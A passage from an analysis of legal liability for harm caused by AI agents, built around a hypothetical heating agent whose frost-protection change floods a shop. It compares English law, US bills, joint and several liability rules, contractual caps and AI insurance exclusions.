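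Weil's warning is strongest for rules like that one. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that the lack of AI legislation does not leave English victims without remedies. The Taskforce can say this because a victim can sue in negligence without proving intent. But a hacked company's loss is often purely financial, which can defeat a negligence claim, and the claim also fails if everyone involved took reasonable care. Because of these two limits, nobody may have to pay for quite serious harm.

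Members of Congress have responded with proposals that set different standards.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, Senators Hawley and Murphy | Operators of agents | They knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking |
| | Developers of agents | They knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place |
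| CLAIM Act, Representative Trahan | Developers | Their AI caused harm, even if they took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill | Developers | The system had a defective design, lacked proper warnings, broke an express warranty or was unreasonably dangerous |

The Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and carry both criminal and civil liability, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). It is stricter on developers, who are liable for dangers they should have known about, than on operators, who must actually have known. Whether a developer meets the requirement of reasonable safeguards depends on how it used its control over the agent. Josh Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI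 agents* (2026).

Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act would instead hold the developer liable because it is the developer, regardless of what it could have done to prevent the harm. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and allow lawsuits by injured people and by federal and state attorneys general, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

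None of these proposals is law. Hawley and Chris Murphy announced their bill on 1 October 2026, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced. According to her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan released hers on 7 October as a discussion draft, meaning a text for comment that has not yet been introduced in Congress. On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

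The proposals would give the shopkeeper very different results if the pipe had burst in America and everyone had taken reasonable care. For example, the manager might have locked the frost protection, but a fault that no sensible test would have found let the agent bypass the lock. A negligence claim would fail, and the Hawley-Murphy bill would not help because nobody hacked anything. Trahan's approach could let the shopkeeper recover his losses from the developer. It would not make the manager liable, even though the agent was part of the manager's business, unless the manager had done enough of the work of building the agent to count as a developer too.

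## Dividing the loss among those who are liable

In a different version of the burst pipe case, everyone is at fault. The developer carelessly released an update that made its model cut costs more aggressively, the manager left frost protection among the settings the agent could change, and the tenant tapped "yes" to a warning on the screen that the protection was about to turn off. All three are liable for the same £100,000 of ruined stock.

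In England, the shopkeeper can make a developer that was "only 30% to blame" pay for the whole loss. The developer's share of the blame affects only how much it and the others who are liable owe one another afterwards.

### What the shopkeeper can collect

Under joint and several liability, each liable party owes the injured person the whole loss. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* explains that a party made to pay all of it can often seek reimbursement from the others. Under several liability, a court works out how much each party contributed to the harm, and each pays only that proportion. The shopkeeper never gets more than £100,000 under either rule. If one party cannot pay, the other wrongdoers bear the shortfall under joint and several liability, while the injured person bears it under several liability.

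English law makes each person who causes the same damage liable for all of it, so the shopkeeper can sue whichever of the three has the most money. If he isn't paid, he can sue another. But under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, he normally recovers his legal costs only in the case that reaches judgment first, so he has good reason to sue everyone at once.

The shopkeeper's own carelessness would reduce the total. If he had heard water running at five in the morning and gone back to bed, a court might put 20% of the blame on him and award £80,000. Americans call this comparative fault, and the rules vary by state. According to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, a claimant who is 75% at fault still recovers 25% of the loss under the "pure" version. Under the "modified" version, a claimant gets nothing once his own fault reaches 50 or 51%, depending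 on the state. The figures below assume that the shopkeeper did nothing wrong.

### What the parties owe one another

In England, a party that has paid can claim contribution from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. The parties can be liable on different legal grounds, so a negligent manager could claim against a developer that supplied a defective product. In an example from CMS's *Obtaining a contribution towards another's losses*, an owner sues a contractor over a defective wall, and the contractor claims the money back from the subcontractor who built it.

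However, the other party must also have been liable to the injured person. The tenant in the original version of the story had no warning of danger and probably breached no duty to the shopkeeper, so only the tenant who tapped "yes" would owe the manager a share under the Act.

The court awards whatever amount it finds "just and equitable", given how far the other party was responsible for the damage. This can range from nothing to a complete indemnity. An NHS trust that took every care but was liable to its patient under a non-delegable duty could reasonably ask a careless developer for the full sum. If the court sees no reason to distinguish between two parties, it can divide the loss equally, as in *Viasystems*.

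Judges have some freedom in dividing the loss, but less than the phrase "just and equitable" suggests. Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution* reports the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK International* that judges can consider factors that did not help cause the damage, but should give them a limited role.

If the manager settles with the shopkeeper in good faith for £85,000, it can still seek contribution to that sum. It does not have to prove that it was liable, as long as it would have been liable on the facts the shopkeeper alleged.

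### Principles for setting the shares

The tests of control and integration help to decide who is liable, but neither produces a percentage. At least five principles could.

Dividing the loss by **degree of control** would base each party's share on how much it could direct, limit or stop the agent. Going by the table of points of control, the manager would bear most of the loss in the original burst-pipe case. Kolt warns against relying on control alone, because that would reward operators for giving up control. Counting control that a party had the right to exercise but didn't removes much, but not all, of that incentive.

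English courts would probably start with the part each party played in causing the harm. Those parts are hard to compare here because the tenant's request, the manager's permission and the developer's update were all necessary for the accident, and none was more necessary than the others. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe an easier case from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in which two waste plants, one with human staff and one with an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. That case is easier because each plant's share can be measured in litres. There is no common unit for comparing a system prompt with a model update.

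Simulations might give a rough measure of how much each party's choice mattered. If the old model turned off frost protection in 10 runs out of 100 and the updated model did so in 70, that would be strong evidence against the developer. But if neither model would have turned it off in any run with the setting locked, that would be strong evidence against the manager. The court would still have to decide how to weigh the two choices when both mattered a lot.

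**Benefit.** Lord Burrows's reason for vicarious liability was that an organisation should pay for wrongs in work it benefits from. Suppose the manager saves £48,000 a year in wages and fuel after paying the developer £12,000. Leaving aside the tenant's small saving, the developer gets a fifth of the benefit, so it would bear a fifth of the loss if loss were divided by benefit. Benefit is a poor guide to contribution because the developer would bear that same fifth whether its update was faultless or reckless. It may still be a good reason for making a business liable to outsiders.

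Kolt proposes to look at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A court would consider who had information such as safety-test results, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the technical skill and money to take precautions or pay for damage.

In the original case the two criteria point to different companies, because the manager could have prevented the accident by changing one setting, while the developer is probably far richer. The criteria also seem relevant to different questions. Resources matter a great deal to whether the shopkeeper gets paid. Once he has been paid, the developer's wealth has little bearing on its responsibility for the pipe, and *Warwicker* leaves an English court little room to consider that wealth. Ability to prevent the harm is much closer to the Act's test.

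Kolt also identifies a problem with holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. Companies like OpenAI and Google may respond by no longer making heating agents, for example, and leave them to smaller firms with less money, whose products may be less safe. That would be worse on both of his criteria.

**Autonomy.** *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European technology-policy think tank Interface, proposes moving liability from user to developer as an agent becomes more autonomous. It sorts agents into five levels by the range of their tasks, who decides when and how they act, and what they can access. Users would remain mostly liable for agents at levels 1 and 2. Responsibility would start to shift at the middle levels, and the developer would bear most of it at level 5, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

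The model is Britain's law on automated vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself. On civil liability, Interface says that under an earlier Act of 2018 the insurer pays the victim quickly and can then claim from the manufacturer or software company. Interface admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a regulator has to authorise a self-driving car before it can be used on the road, but nobody authorises AI agents, so their users must take more care in choosing them. Interface would therefore leave users with some responsibility, even at level 5.

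The scheme is most useful for separating the tenant from everybody else. It helps much less with dividing the loss between the manager and the developer, because it has only two categories and its "developer" category includes anyone who shapes what the agent can do. The manager wrote the prompt and set the permissions, so it probably falls in the same category as the company that trained the model. The levels are also hard to apply, because the heating agent's narrow job suggests a low level, while the tenant's lack of say in how it does that job suggests a high one.

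A user can also raise an agent's autonomy by switching off its requests for approval. Interface's scale, applied mechanically, would then shift liability to the developer, but Yao thinks a user who understood the risk may deserve a larger share. Yao seems right, and Interface also insists that users take care in deciding to deploy an agent, which leads to a similar conclusion.

The five principles compare as follows when the facts change.

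| Principle | Original burst pipe | Burst pipe after a careless update | Apple tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of control | Mostly manager | Manager and developer | Mostly developer, some for the user |
| Causal part | Mostly manager | Mostly developer, if the manager's settings were safe before | Mostly developer |
| Benefit | Mostly manager | Mostly manager | Developer, some for the user |
| Kolt's criteria | Manager for prevention, developer for resources | Developer on both, unless the manager could have tested the update | Developer on both |
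| Interface's levels | Little for the tenant, no split between the companies | The same | Mostly developer |

The example of the careless update shows most clearly how these methods differ. The update makes no difference if the loss is divided by benefit, but it increases the share of the company that made the mistake if the loss is divided by causal part or by ability to prevent the harm. An English court would probably also increase that company's share.

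### The £100,000 in three situations

In this example, a court sets the shares at 60% for the manager (the deployer), 30% for the developer and 10% for the tenant (the user). These shares do not come from any decided case, and another judge could easily choose others.

In the first situation, everyone can pay. The shopkeeper collects £100,000 from the manager. The manager then recovers £30,000 from the developer and £10,000 from the tenant, and bears the remaining £60,000 itself.

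In the second, the manager's contract with the developer caps the developer's share at £12,000. The manager recovers that and the tenant's £10,000, and bears the remaining £78,000. This includes the £18,000 that the cap prevents it from recovering, which the manager bears alone because it agreed to the cap and the tenant did not.

In the third case, the manager is insolvent and has no insurance. With several-only liability, the shopkeeper gets £30,000 from the developer and £10,000 from the tenant, and loses the other £60,000. With joint and several liability, he gets the full £100,000, and the developer and tenant cover the manager's share. If the court divides that share three to one, in proportion to their own shares, the developer pays another £45,000 and the tenant another £15,000.

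| Situation | Manager bears | Developer bears | Tenant bears | Shopkeeper loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager pays and recovers the shares | £60,000 | £30,000 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Developer's share capped at £12,000 | £78,000 | £12,000 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Manager insolvent, several-only liability | £0 | £30,000 | £10,000 | £60,000 |
| Manager insolvent, joint and several liability | £0 | £75,000 | £25,000 | £0 |

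The last row shows why people object to joint liability. A tenant who tapped one button owes £25,000, and would owe far more if the developer also became insolvent. In the row above, most of the loss stays with the only person who did nothing wrong. That seems harder to justify, and a court might reduce what the tenant owes under joint liability by putting more of the missing share on the developer.

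The contractual cap does not help the developer in the third situation, because the shopkeeper is not bound by it and the only party whose claims it limits has no money to bring one.

### How American states differ

American states have taken almost every position between those last two rows. The American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026), compiled for medical cases, lists Alabama as keeping full joint and several liability. At the other extreme, Arkansas courts enter a separate judgment against each defendant for its own percentage of fault, according to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability*.

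In California, defendants are severally liable for non-economic damages such as pain and suffering, but can still be jointly liable for economic losses such as ruined stock. According to a California appeal court in *Armstrong World Industries v. Aetna* (1996), quoted by the legal research company Alexi, the rule was changed to stop a defendant who was barely at fault from paying for everything when one who was more at fault became insolvent.

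Other states set a percentage threshold. In Texas, a defendant pays only its own share unless it is more than 50% responsible, according to *Joint and Several Liability Reform* by the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), which campaigns for limits on liability. According to ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability*, Tennessee has abolished the joint rule, and in South Dakota a party with less than half the fault pays at most twice its own share. ATRA also describes a 2005 West Virginia law under which a claimant who was still unpaid after six months could have the missing amount reallocated to defendants who were at least 10% responsible.

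If the manager were insolvent and the shares were the same, the outcome for the shopkeeper would vary greatly from state to state. The figures stay in pounds for comparison.

| Rule | State | Shopkeeper collects |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint and several liability | Alabama | £100,000 |
| Joint for economic loss | California | £100,000 |
| Several, then reallocation | West Virginia (2005 law) | £100,000, after a wait |
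| Joint up to twice a party's share | South Dakota | £80,000 |
| Joint only past the 50% mark | Texas | £40,000 |
| Several only | Tennessee | £40,000 |

The Texan rule makes the manager, at 60%, liable for the whole loss, and the manager is the one party that cannot pay.

Texas also lets a defendant name other responsible parties whom the claimant has not sued, and any fault the jury assigns to them reduces the defendants' shares. This could matter a good deal for AI agents, whose supply chains may include a model host, a tool supplier and a data supplier as well as the developer. Several-only liability suits accidents between two cars much better than accidents involving software from many companies, because the more companies a defendant can name, the less the claimant may collect from those he sued.

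### Caps and indemnities

The cap in the second situation works because the 1978 Act leaves contracts between the wrongdoers in force. They can agree to limit or exclude contribution, and one can promise to cover the other's loss (an indemnity).

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. The limit covers negligence and strict product liability. A manager paying £1,000 a month would have the £12,000 cap assumed above.

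Because the limit protects both sides, the shopkeeper's choice of defendant could decide which company bears most of the loss. If the shopkeeper collected from the developer first, the developer could recover only £12,000 from the manager and £10,000 from the tenant, and would bear the remaining £78,000. Either company might argue that a contribution claim is not a claim for "damages" under the contract. An arbitrator in Dublin would probably decide this for British customers, since the terms choose Irish law and arbitration there.

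The limit does not apply to indemnities, and these are lopsided. Anthropic promises to cover its customers against outsiders' claims about intellectual property, which would not include a claim over a burst pipe. Customers promise to cover Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to what they or their users submit to the model, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. Anthropic could argue that the shopkeeper's claim was related to the tenant's request to cut the heating bill. If that argument succeeded, the manager would have to reimburse everything Anthropic paid the shopkeeper, without any cap. The exceptions cover the protected company's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law and breach of contract, but do not name ordinary carelessness. An arbitrator may well read the customer's promise more narrowly, since nearly everything a model does is related to something a person submitted.

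OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also make people who use its agentic features responsible for the actions those features take, for suitable oversight and for any purchases made on their behalf. A developer with similar terms in the apple tree case would argue that its customer should pay for the neighbour's tree, although consumer law might stop it from relying on an unfair term. For merchants, OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* cap the company's total liability at $1,000.

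None of these terms binds the shopkeeper, because he made no contract with the developer. His claim is in tort, which, as Interface notes, lets an injured person seek compensation without a contract. The developer cannot use the manager's promise to reimburse it as a defence against the shopkeeper's claim.

If the shopkeeper's lease had limited the manager's liability for water damage to £50,000, the shopkeeper could collect no more than that from the manager. The 1978 Act would apply the same limit to contribution, so a developer that had paid the full £100,000 could recover at most £50,000 from the manager, even though the manager's share was £60,000. The Act applies a cap to contribution only if the cap would have limited the injured person's own claim.

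### When the insurer will not pay

If the manager's insurance excludes the loss, the manager still owes the shopkeeper the same amount but has to pay it from its own money, and a small firm may not have £78,000.

American insurers have had standard wording for such exclusions since January 2026, when the data company Verisk issued three forms. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes one, CG 40 47, that removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create content or responses. The heating agent runs on a language model, so it seems to fit that definition, but the manager could argue that the pipe burst because of a command to a boiler, which is not the kind of content the exclusion applies to.

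Some insurers go further, such as Berkley, whose "absolute" exclusion for certain professional and directors' policies applies to the use of AI by "any person or entity". A policyholder could therefore lose cover because of a supplier's software. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that insurers increasingly write their own definitions of AI, some of which include autonomous agents. One presenter thought the result could be "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role".

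It is hard to tell how many businesses have already lost AI cover. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to LaPorte's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* But an insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not put it in every policy. In July, a person who helped write the Verisk forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) reported that the forms were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not yet checked theirs.

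Many insurance policies still do not mention AI. That may help the manager, because a policy that covers property damage and has no AI exclusion may well cover this accident. But it also makes a dispute more likely, as Rosanes (2026) points out in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, and the shopkeeper may have to wait while the manager and its insurer argue.

Businesses can buy separate cover. Testudo, a specialist firm, designed a policy that covers property damage caused by relying on AI output or interacting with it. It expected to sell to companies that use other firms' AI systems, not to developers or to vendors that adapt a model into their own products. A manager that bought a finished heating agent looks like the intended customer. One that built its agent on a rented model might have more trouble getting cover, especially if it also supplied the agent to other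 buildings.

Interface proposes that insurers compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as with automated vehicles. This would help the shopkeeper more than any particular division of the loss, because he could restock his shop even if the manager's and developer's insurers spent two years arguing over the 60% and 30% shares.
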